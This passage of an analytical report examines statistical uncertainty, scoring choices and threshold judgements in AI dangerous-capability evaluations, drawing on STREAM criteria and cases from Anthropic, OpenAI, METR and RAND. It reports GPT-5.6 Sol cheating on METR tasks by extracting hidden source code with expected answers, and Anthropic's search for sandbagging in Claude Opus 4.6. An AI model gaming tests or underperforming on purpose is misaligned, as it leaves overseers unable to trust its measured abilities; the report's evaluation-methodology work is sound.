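V_q measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and V_r measures how much its results vary on a single question. More runs per question shrink only the V_r term, while more questions shrink both. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, V_q is 1/12 and V_r is 1/6. Running each question twice then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

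*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises guidance that the institute published in February 2026. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy matters more for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker won't ask the exact questions in the test.

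The way a developer calculates an interval determines which noise it covers:

| Method | Choice of questions | Randomness between runs | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, using the spread between questions | Covered | Covered | Random mistakes only |
| Several runs, using the spread between their total scores | Not covered | Covered | Random mistakes only |
| Several runs, using the spread between each question's average | Covered | Covered | Random mistakes only |

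STREAM's invented example appears to use the second method. The model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The runs have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and 1.96 × 8.2 / √10 is about 5.1 points, close to the interval's half-width of 5.2. If the test had 48 questions of evenly spread difficulty, an interval that also accounted for the choice of questions would run from about 38% to 56%. STREAM should require developers to state which kind of interval they are reporting, which it doesn't do.

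These methods don't account for a grader's consistent mistakes, which remain however often the developer repeats the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions prediction-powered inference, which corrects the score using a sample of answers that people have also graded. Suppose a model grader passes 60% of 500 answers. On another 100 answers, which experts also grade, it passes 8 that they fail and fails 2 that they pass. The grader's pass rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 54%. The interval moves from 56–64% to about 47–61%, widening because it now includes uncertainty about the grader's error. An expert pass rate of 55% would fall below the first interval but inside the second.

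### What STREAM requires

Criterion 4.i covers the choice of summary statistics. For half credit, a developer must report the statistics that best represent the model's performance, such as the average share of correct answers, or the average and highest scores on an open-ended test. For full credit, it must present them in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph, and briefly justify the choice.

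Criterion 4.ii requires a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty. The report must state the confidence level of any interval, since a 95% interval is about twice as wide as a range of one standard error on each side. Full credit also requires the number of runs and clearly labelled uncertainty figures.

Stating the number of runs lets readers check the reported interval. McCaslin and colleagues give the same interval, 42.1% to 52.5%, for ten runs in one example and five in another. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, five runs would give roughly ±7 points, so the interval fits only the ten-run example.

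### Miller's proposals

In a paper written at Anthropic, Miller recommends that evaluators report the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. His other recommendations address common mistakes in estimating the standard error.

Test questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. Treating them as independent makes a score look more precise than it is. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions in 588 groups, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Biology tests can have the same problem. One of STREAM's invented tests has 48 questions with an average of six steps each, or 288 steps in total. If a model gets 60% of the steps right, the standard error is 2.9 points if the steps are independent, but 7.1 points if all the steps in a question succeed or fail together.

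Evaluators should also compare two models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose a new model scores 60% on 100 questions and its predecessor scores 52%. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 8-point difference has a margin of about ±14 points. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, the paired margin is about ±10, so the gain could still be due to chance. Outsiders can't calculate the paired margin unless the developer publishes it or the correlation.

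Miller advises against lowering the temperature setting just to make scores steadier. In one of his examples, a model that always gives its most likely answer has three times as much variance between questions as the original model, so the total variance doesn't fall. The International Network notes that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests.

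His last recommendation is to calculate in advance how small a difference a test can detect. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap between two models 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often far smaller. Anthropic's private test for Claude Opus 4, for example, had 33 questions. By the same formula, and assuming evenly spread difficulty, a test of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more, or 19 if each model answered every question ten times. A finding of no significant change from the previous model on such a test rules out only a very large jump.

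### The best score and the number of attempts

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful statistics in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour. The maximum usually shows the most worrying output, and it may indicate what the model could do with better tools. The International Network similarly suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

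The maximum matters more than the mean when an attacker needs only one success and can recognise it. A beginner following a long laboratory procedure can't, so the mean matters more in that case. If each of ten steps needs correct advice and the model is right 90% of the time, the beginner gets through all ten only about 35% of the time.

A best score also rises with the number of attempts, even if the model stays the same. The table shows the expected results for a model that averages 50% on 48 questions of evenly spread difficulty.

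| Attempts | Best complete run | Best answer to each question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 57% | 83% |
| 10 | 59% | 91% |
| 100 | 65% | 99% |

A developer could truthfully report the model's best result from ten attempts as either 59%, the score of its best run, or 91%, the score from taking its best answer to each question. A developer that wants to look cautious could report 91%, and one that wants to show little change from an older model could compare scores from different numbers of attempts. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts and state whether the testers chose the best run or the best answer to each question. Taking the most common answer, as OpenAI did over 32 attempts with GPT-Rosalind-6, usually raises a score by much less, if at all, because the right answer has to come up more often than any wrong one.

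Knowing the number of runs can also help readers tell whether the best score was due to something other than luck. In STREAM's invented example, the model's maximum score is 68.8%, which is 2.6 standard deviations above its mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, there is only about a 4% chance that any of ten runs would score that high. According to the example, the likely reason is that the run's prompt used a more academic framing. The result is therefore evidence about elicitation, and the developer ought to run the academic version ten times as well.

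Two models with the same average score can also gain different amounts from repeated attempts. Suppose both score 30%, but one always solves the same three tasks out of ten, while the other has a 30% chance on every task. After ten attempts at each task, the first has still solved 30% of them and the second about 97%. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran each task five times say the second model's kind of failure is worse for businesses because they can't fix it with a targeted repair. It is also worse for safety when an attacker can keep trying.

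The statistical models in NIST's February guidance separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent in one set than the other. Reports can give readers this information more simply by publishing the number of successes on each task.

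### Three out of ten and six out of ten

AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in its simulated network attack, The Last Ones. It was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, a later version finished in 6 of 10. The success rate appears to have doubled.

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with so few attempts, so statisticians often use the Wilson interval. For a success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

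[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If one version of a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and a later version in 6 of 10, the 95% Wilson intervals for their success rates are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. These intervals overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't show whether the rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the rates directly. It calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if both versions were equally good. Here the p-value is about 0.37, so the results are weak evidence of improvement. Detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power would take about 40 runs of each version.

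Other results suggest that the later version is probably better. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's report that the later version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined results from several cyber benchmarks and describes the later version as much stronger. A report that claimed a doubling from the 10-run results alone would have been right that the later version was better, but would not have had enough evidence for the size of the improvement.

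The 3 successes were enough to show that Mythos Preview can carry out such an attack. Even if its true success rate were 11%, the bottom of the interval, an attacker with five attempts would have about a 44% chance of at least one success. But the interval covers only repeated attempts at this one network, and more runs of The Last Ones would not show how the model does on a different network.

The number of steps completed in a run gives more information than a pass or fail. If a report listed this number for each run, readers could see whether the failed runs stopped at step 5 or step 31, and whether they all stopped at the same step.

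### No successes

When a model never succeeds, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which is absurd. A better approach is to find the highest success rate that would still produce a run of failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model fails all 10 of 10 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. With 100 failures in 100 attempts, the upper limit falls to about 3%, and with 300 in 300, to about 1%. When every attempt fails and there are more than about 30 attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation of the limit.

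Whether a 3% success rate is reassuring depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. On AISI's cyber tasks, where an attempt cost about $10, the 300 attempts needed to lower the limit to 1% would cost about $3,000, so a developer has little excuse for stopping at ten attempts.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Ten failures on ten different tasks don't show that the model would fail ten times on the easiest of them. The limit also applies only to the prompts, tools and token budget that the testers used.

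### When scoring rules matter more than chance

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using a 50% success rate where AISI had used 80%. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR scored the attempts in three ways.

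| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The second and third estimates lie outside the interval around the first. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would think the upper limit was a working week, but in the second row it is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts widened the interval so much because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

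None of the three methods is clearly right. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task, and exploiting a flaw in the test may itself be a worrying skill. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so its standard method may partly measure the effect of the instructions.

METR called none of the figures robust and published all of them. Developers should do the same whenever a defensible scoring choice changes the result this much. STREAM requires an explanation of important scoring details but doesn't clearly require results under a different scoring rule. Choices about how to score refusals and partial credit raise the same problem, as does removing a few disputed questions from a small test.

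### Does an interval measure uncertainty about risk?

A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if the testers repeated the test with new runs or similar questions and kept everything else the same. Much of the uncertainty about risk comes from what they kept the same, such as the prompts, the scoring rule and the choice of test. A developer could ask 1,000 questions, report a margin of ±3 points, and still have tested a skill that no attacker needs. The narrow interval might then make a weak argument look rigorous.

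Official guidance doesn't settle what a report must say about statistical uncertainty. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on running and reporting benchmarks. The Princeton researchers quote the draft as warning that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or task conditions. The International Network asks for standard errors or intervals but treats the interpretation of results as out of scope.

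Intervals are still worth printing because many claims in model reports are about scores. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5's score of 0.802 on one pathogen task with a threshold of 0.80, and readers need the interval to know whether the score was distinguishable from the threshold. A wide interval is a good reason to doubt such a claim, but a narrow one removes only the doubt about sampling. Readers can learn more about the risk from an interval when the test is closer to the real harm. The interval from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed that a fivefold uplift was very unlikely for novices like its participants, and no interval around a quiz score could show that.

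An uncertainty interval may contribute little to a conclusion about whether a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

Physicists often report two margins for a measurement, one for random error and one for possible faults in the method. Developers could do the same by printing the sampling interval beside the range of scores from other reasonable prompts, budgets and scoring rules. Readers could then see whether a developer needed more questions or a better test. For the invented model M, the sampling interval ran from 41% to 63%, while an institute's better prompts raised the score from 52% to 58%, so the small number of questions was the bigger problem. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring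 rule was the bigger problem.

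## How a score is linked to a capability threshold

Even a precise score doesn't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because developers define their thresholds in terms of real harm rather than test scores. For example, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity, if it can independently discover unknown flaws in secure software, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. No benchmark score is equivalent to that definition, so OpenAI has to decide which results would show that a model meets it.

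Three of STREAM's criteria ask developers to explain this decision.

| Criterion | Half credit | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.ii Each test | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores, why those, whether the developer set them before or after the test, and any departure from the test designer's own reading |
| 6.i The conclusion | The verdict on capability and risk, and what the developer did because of it | How much each test counted, and any important evidence from elsewhere |
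| 6.ii What would have changed it | Results or other evidence that could have significantly changed the verdict | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |

A developer earns full credit under 1.ii for a minor test just by disclosing that the test played little part in the assessment. The headings in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card similarly separate tests "used to assess" a threshold from "additional informational assessments". This shows readers which tests counted toward the assessment, but not how much each one counted.

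### Easy tests and hard tests

A test can be easier or harder than the harmful task it stands in for. Failing an easy test, such as multiple-choice questions about mistakes in a protocol, is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing is weak evidence that it has the capability, because many harmless models also pass.

A hard test is at least as difficult as causing the real harm. A model that can't cause that harm would almost never pass it, so a pass is strong evidence of danger. A model that fails might still manage the easier task an attacker needs, so a failure is only weak evidence of safety.

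The table shows both kinds of test for a reader who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the capability. The easy test has the same figures as the test used earlier to answer the sceptics.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance of capability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 70% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Hard | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

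Easy tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm one, and the reverse is true of hard tests. For the many tests of intermediate difficulty, a developer might set two scores, a low one that rules the capability out and a high one that rules it in. The report should describe any result between the two as inconclusive.

### Why 60%?

STREAM's invented example for 1.ii uses an easy multiple-choice test. The developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. It reasons that undergraduates in scientific subjects average 60%, and that multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that scores below the undergraduate average is therefore unlikely to give expert advice in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence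 of the capability and would call for further tests.

Because the developer gives its reasons, readers can check them for weaknesses. The developer admits that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most attackers wouldn't use. A model that answered 75% of the relevant questions correctly but only 20% of the others would score 58.5% overall. The rule would clear it, even though it scored well above 60% on the relevant questions. The developer could avoid this by applying the rule only to those questions.

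Chance also affects the result. A model that would answer 65% of such questions correctly in the long run has about a 12% chance of scoring below 60% on a 100-question test. A stricter rule would require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 60%, which on 100 questions means a score of 50% or less. That rule would clear fewer harmless models, so the developer needs to decide whether it is worse to clear a dangerous model or to fail to clear a harmless one, and the report should state which rule the developer used.

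### Combining several tests

STREAM doesn't expect any single test to settle the matter. In its example for 6.ii, a model moves up to a risk tier called "Elevated Concern" if it meets at least three of five conditions:

- It beats the average human expert on two or more chemical and biological benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points in an uplift trial.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
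- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat for four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that it needs stronger safeguards for release.

A developer with a rule like this gets full credit under 6.i for stating it, because the rule already determines how much each result counts.

Requiring several conditions protects the verdict against one bad test. Suppose the conditions are independent, and a dangerous model meets each one 80% of the time and a harmless model 20% of the time. The more conditions the developer requires, the less likely it is to flag a harmless model and the more likely it is to miss a dangerous one.

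| Conditions required | Dangerous models that the rule catches | Harmless models that it also catches |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 67% |
| Two | 99% | 26% |
| Three | 94% | 6% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

Under these assumptions, requiring three out of five makes each mistake about 6% of the time. A developer that thinks missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm would require only two, and would put extra safeguards on about a quarter of its harmless models. The report should therefore justify the number required as well as the conditions. Real tests also share weaknesses, such as the same poor prompts, so the actual error rates would be higher.

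STREAM's rule has other problems. A rate of getting past safeguards measures the safeguards, not the model's underlying ability, so better filters could keep a more capable model in the lower tier. The rule also weights every condition equally, although STREAM's example for 6.i, for the same invented model, calls the uplift trial the primary evidence. A model that raised novices' success by 60 points and met only one other condition would stay in the lower tier. A model that narrowly missed four conditions would be treated the same as one that missed them by a wide margin. A developer can reduce these problems by letting the strongest evidence trigger the higher tier on its own, and by publishing the result for each condition as well as the count.

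### The case for fixing scores in advance

Test results usually arrive shortly before a planned release, when a company has strong reasons to prefer one verdict. If nobody has written down what a worrying score would be, the people interpreting a score of 63% can honestly choose a cut-off of 65%, because there are usually reasonable arguments for both 60% and 65%. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to register their interpretations beforehand to prevent this. They note that other sciences widely adopted pre-registration after many published findings failed to replicate.

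A developer can register its cut-offs privately with a third party to avoid publishing anything sensitive. In STREAM's example, an invented developer sends its five conditions to the British and American government institutes on 15 December 2024 and finishes its chemical and biological tests by 23 December. These dates help show that the developer set its conditions before it knew the final results, but developers often run the same tests on earlier versions of a model, and those scores would let them guess the final ones. A report should also give the date when the developer first ran each test on any version of the model.

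A developer can still change its interpretation of a score after pre-registering it. STREAM allows this when new facts come to light, provided that the developer acknowledges the change. A developer could also pre-register a cut-off that is too high, such as 95%, but an institute that receives the number before the test can at least object while there is still time to change it.

### The case for overall judgement

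Developers have good reasons not to use a formula to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Once models score near the top of a test, a rule written for last year's models may give the wrong answer for this year's. A company that promised to treat any model scoring above 60% on an easy quiz as dangerous would soon have to treat all its models that way, including those that couldn't help anyone with laboratory work. A formula also leaves out evidence that its writers didn't expect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

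Company policy has moved the same way. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework. The danger is that flexible judgement also suits a company that wants to release its model. Three reports from 2026 show how well each approach works in practice.

### Claude Opus 4.6: the rule-out tests saturate

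In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's next threshold for automating AI research, which concerned replacing its entry-level researchers. The newsletter *The Memo* by lifearchitect (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its saturated automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that level of autonomy.

According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis on the forum LessWrong, the threshold on Anthropic's code-speedup task was a 100-fold speedup, and Opus 4.6 passed it even with the company's standard software.

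A rule that treated those scores as proof of the capability would probably have given the wrong result. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, thought the company was right to release the model under its existing safeguards. But he also thought the company's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

This supports the developers' case only in part. A score above a rule-out mark does not prove danger, so a well-written rule would have told Anthropic to seek stronger evidence and specified what kind. Anthropic instead turned to its survey of 16 staff, whose estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. That range is too wide to settle much. By METR's account, Anthropic inferred from the model's inability to replace entry-level researchers that the risk of it automating any kind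 of research and development was very low, which is a broad conclusion to base on 16 opinions.

Before running the survey, Anthropic could have decided on the question, how many worrying answers would change the verdict, and how to check those answers. If the company followed up only with the five people whose first answers were worrying, the number of worrying answers could only fall. A fair procedure would ask everyone the same follow-up questions.

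Because Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, it prepared a separate public report on the risk of sabotage by the model, consistent with what its policy required at that threshold.

### Claude Opus 5.5: a twofold speed-up

By September 2026 Anthropic was judging the AI research threshold in a more measurable way. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model had not crossed the threshold because it was far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and because internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development.

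Even when a threshold sets a number for the pace of AI progress, the developer still has to decide how to measure that pace, which earlier period to compare it with, how many months count as sustained, and how much of any gain to credit to AI. Anthropic measures the pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. This lets it compare how fast its models' scores rose before and after a chosen date.

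According to *Section 2*, the notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, scores rose between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast after the break as before it, depending on the date Anthropic chose for the break. Anthropic still concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. It had traced the gains to human research, and early claims of large contributions by AI had not held up under investigation. It also argued that the index reflects the models that came before Mythos Preview, and that making staff about four times as productive doesn't make progress four times as fast. These arguments are reasonable, but they mean the verdict depended on the attribution and hardly at all on the factor of two.

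Outside testing of Opus 5.5 was limited. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks, one of them a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could edit METR's draft, though METR approved the final text. The card accurately states that external testing was "consistent with" the verdict, but that testing does not confirm the verdict.

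Six weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Taken at face value, the two figures give a pace due to AI of

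1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times the old one. The ends of the interval give about 1.4 and 2.4. On this reading the best estimate falls short of two, but the data can't exclude that Anthropic has passed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought that the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

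Anthropic's own published estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, as Mowshowitz recalls it, to 1.7 in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The threshold concerns the pace of the whole company, so a measure that covers only public models can be months behind. Infobae also lists reasons METR's figure might be too high. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

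Surveys can't replace the index. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. The median answer in the Opus 4.6 survey was a 100% gain, which would have met a twofold criterion if Anthropic had treated individual productivity as the company's pace of progress.

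This threshold therefore needs more pre-registration than a quiz does. Anthropic could file a short plan with an outside body that fixes the index, the comparison period, the number of months, the treatment of unreleased models and the method of attribution. Attribution would still require judgement, but nobody could choose the starting date after seeing the curve.

### GPT-6 Astra: a success on hard tests

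In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 3 September it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Astra became the first model it classified as Critical. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* describes the main evidence, which the table compares with the definition of Critical.

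| Evidence | How it bears on the definition |
|---|---|
| Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without production safeguards, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% | The benchmark uses known flaws, and the definition concerns unknown ones. |
| Astra beat Sol on an internal benchmark of flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. |
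| Astra found and used two unknown flaws during testing | This matches the part about discovery. |
| In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run code outside the browser's protective sandbox | This matches the parts about discovery and well-protected targets. |

The 100% on ExploitBench matters least, though it looks the most impressive. Astra has saturated the benchmark, but a model could turn every known flaw into a working attack without being able to find a new one. A single successful attack on the browser is strong evidence because the test is hard and close to the harm. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the model found unknown flaws in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, and built working exploits.

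The definition requires little or no human guidance, so it also matters how much the experts leading a test helped the model. They might only choose the target and start the model, or they might steer it towards a promising piece of code. A report should describe what they did, how many attempts the model needed and what those attempts cost.

OpenAI could easily have set a rule for this threshold in advance, such as one working attack on a named, fully updated browser without human hints. Such a test wouldn't saturate the way a quiz does, because passing it is nearly the same as having the capability. Pre-registered rules suit thresholds like this one, where an event either happens or doesn't. They suit the AI research threshold less well, because progress speeds up by degrees and people can disagree about the cause.

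### When the conclusion rests on judgement

For many thresholds, then, the final step will be a matter of opinion, but a developer can still explain that opinion in a way that lets others challenge it. Anthropic came close to this with Opus 5.5, which it treated as able to help make known biological weapons but not novel ones. It explained that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Readers can infer that Anthropic would need a different argument for a model without those weaknesses. Anthropic could improve on this by stating how many of them would have to disappear before its verdict changed.

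The table shows what a fuller account might contain for an invented model, M. Its developer couldn't rule out that M is able to fix failed cell cultures.

| What the reader needs | An entry that gives nothing away | A useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of each piece of evidence | The team considered all the evidence together. | The uplift trial, which found little benefit for novices, counted most. The cell-culture score showed only that the team couldn't rule the ability out. Without the other two benchmarks the verdict would have been the same. |
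| Who judged | Experts reviewed the results. | Seven evaluators wrote down their verdicts separately before they met, and two thought that M had crossed the threshold. None of them works on product launches. The head of safety decided. |
| What would have changed their minds | The company will keep monitoring the model. | A score above 61% on the cell-culture test, together with a gain of 15 points or more for novices in the uplift trial. |

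The separate written verdicts matter because people who discuss a result before giving their verdicts tend to converge on the most senior person's view. Staff know the model and the work best, but their employer gains from a particular answer, so readers need to know their roles.

Some of the evidence may be confidential. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November investigation. In response, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. A developer could publish a similar table for its own confidential evidence and add how much each item affected the verdict. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it, which is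 more useful to readers than a confident summary would have been.

A developer could also check whether its judgement is repeatable by giving the same evidence to a second group, perhaps at a government institute, without revealing its own verdict. STREAM already requires developers to report how often human graders agree about the answers to a test, and agreement about the final verdict matters more. If the two groups disagreed, the report should include both verdicts, and the developer would have a good reason to apply the stricter safeguards until it understood why.

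## How negative and inconclusive results are worded

Most readers see only a one-sentence verdict in a summary or news story, and similar sentences can report very different findings. A developer can write that it "found no significant uplift" after a trial with ten participants, but it would need a large trial or a very clear failure by the model to write that it "ruled out significant uplift."

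### Seven common verdicts

| Wording | What it claims | What would justify it | How readers misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruled out" | The model almost certainly lacks the capability | Clear failure, after strong elicitation, on a test much easier than the real task | The model is safe in general |
| "No evidence found" | Testers looked and saw no sign of the capability | An account of where they looked and how likely they were to notice it | Testers showed that the capability is absent |
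| "No significant difference" | Chance could explain the gap between two groups | The size of the groups and a confidence interval for the gap | The groups did equally well |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence is compatible with the capability | Scores above a rule-out mark, or the lack of any good test | The model has the capability, or the developer is only being polite |
| "Treated as High as a precaution" | The developer applies the safeguards without deciding whether the model needs them | The same evidence, and a list of the safeguards | The model has crossed the threshold |
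| "Threshold not crossed" | The developer judges that the model falls short of a written definition | The definition, the evidence on both sides, and what would change the verdict | The model can't help with that kind of harm |
| "Not tested" | Nobody has a result | A reason, and any evidence from similar models | The developer looked and found nothing |

A report of "no evidence found" is only as reliable as the search behind it. Anthropic's search for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 found no explicit case, but the company said it could have missed subtle ones. Without that caveat, many readers would have taken the finding as proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

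Developers seldom write "not tested", so readers usually have to notice that a test is missing. A footnote in Anthropic's June 2026 *System card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 is a useful exception. The red-teamers and trial participants had used an earlier version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic disclosed that it had not directly compared that version with the final one, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

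A developer can report that a model does not cross a capability threshold and still have considerable doubt. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", but also that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Quoting only the first statement makes the company sound much surer than it was.

### RAND's 2024 red-team study

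Two studies from January 2024 show how easily a weak negative result turns into a strong claim. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The 12 teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan.

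Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four of them for biology and four for operations. The overall "viability" score was the geometric mean of the two:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula lowers the score of a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in the other. One team with a model scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was only 2.37.

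Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier", where "their" refers to the models as assistants. They added that they had not measured how far beyond.

A confidence interval calculated from the 12 teams' published scores puts the models' effect between about 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better. For one of the two models alone, the upper end is about 2 points better, roughly the difference between a plan with significant flaws and one with modest flaws. Twelve teams were therefore enough to rule out a very large average benefit, but not a moderate one.

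Differences between the teams made the result noisier. The researchers added three teams to the main 12. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The third was skilled at getting past safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all. Based on the chat logs, its success seemed to come from careful reading of the scientific literature rather than from the model. The experts also didn't discuss its plan as a group, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking off half a point would put it behind the best of the 12 main teams, which scored 5.11 with a model's help.

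One of the models also refused many detailed questions, and its users used Google instead, so the result applies to models with their safeguards working. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that inexpert participants or the limits of the design could have led to the same result even if the models were dangerous. This caveat is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about what the models can do.

The wording of the finding became stronger as it was repeated. The study found the two sets of plans "statistically indistinguishable". RAND's abstract reports that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes a still stronger conclusion from January 2024, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". He thought this might be an overstatement because the study had tested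 only planning. DailyAI quotes a more cautious statement from Mouton, who warned that later models might close the gap in attackers' knowledge.

### OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4

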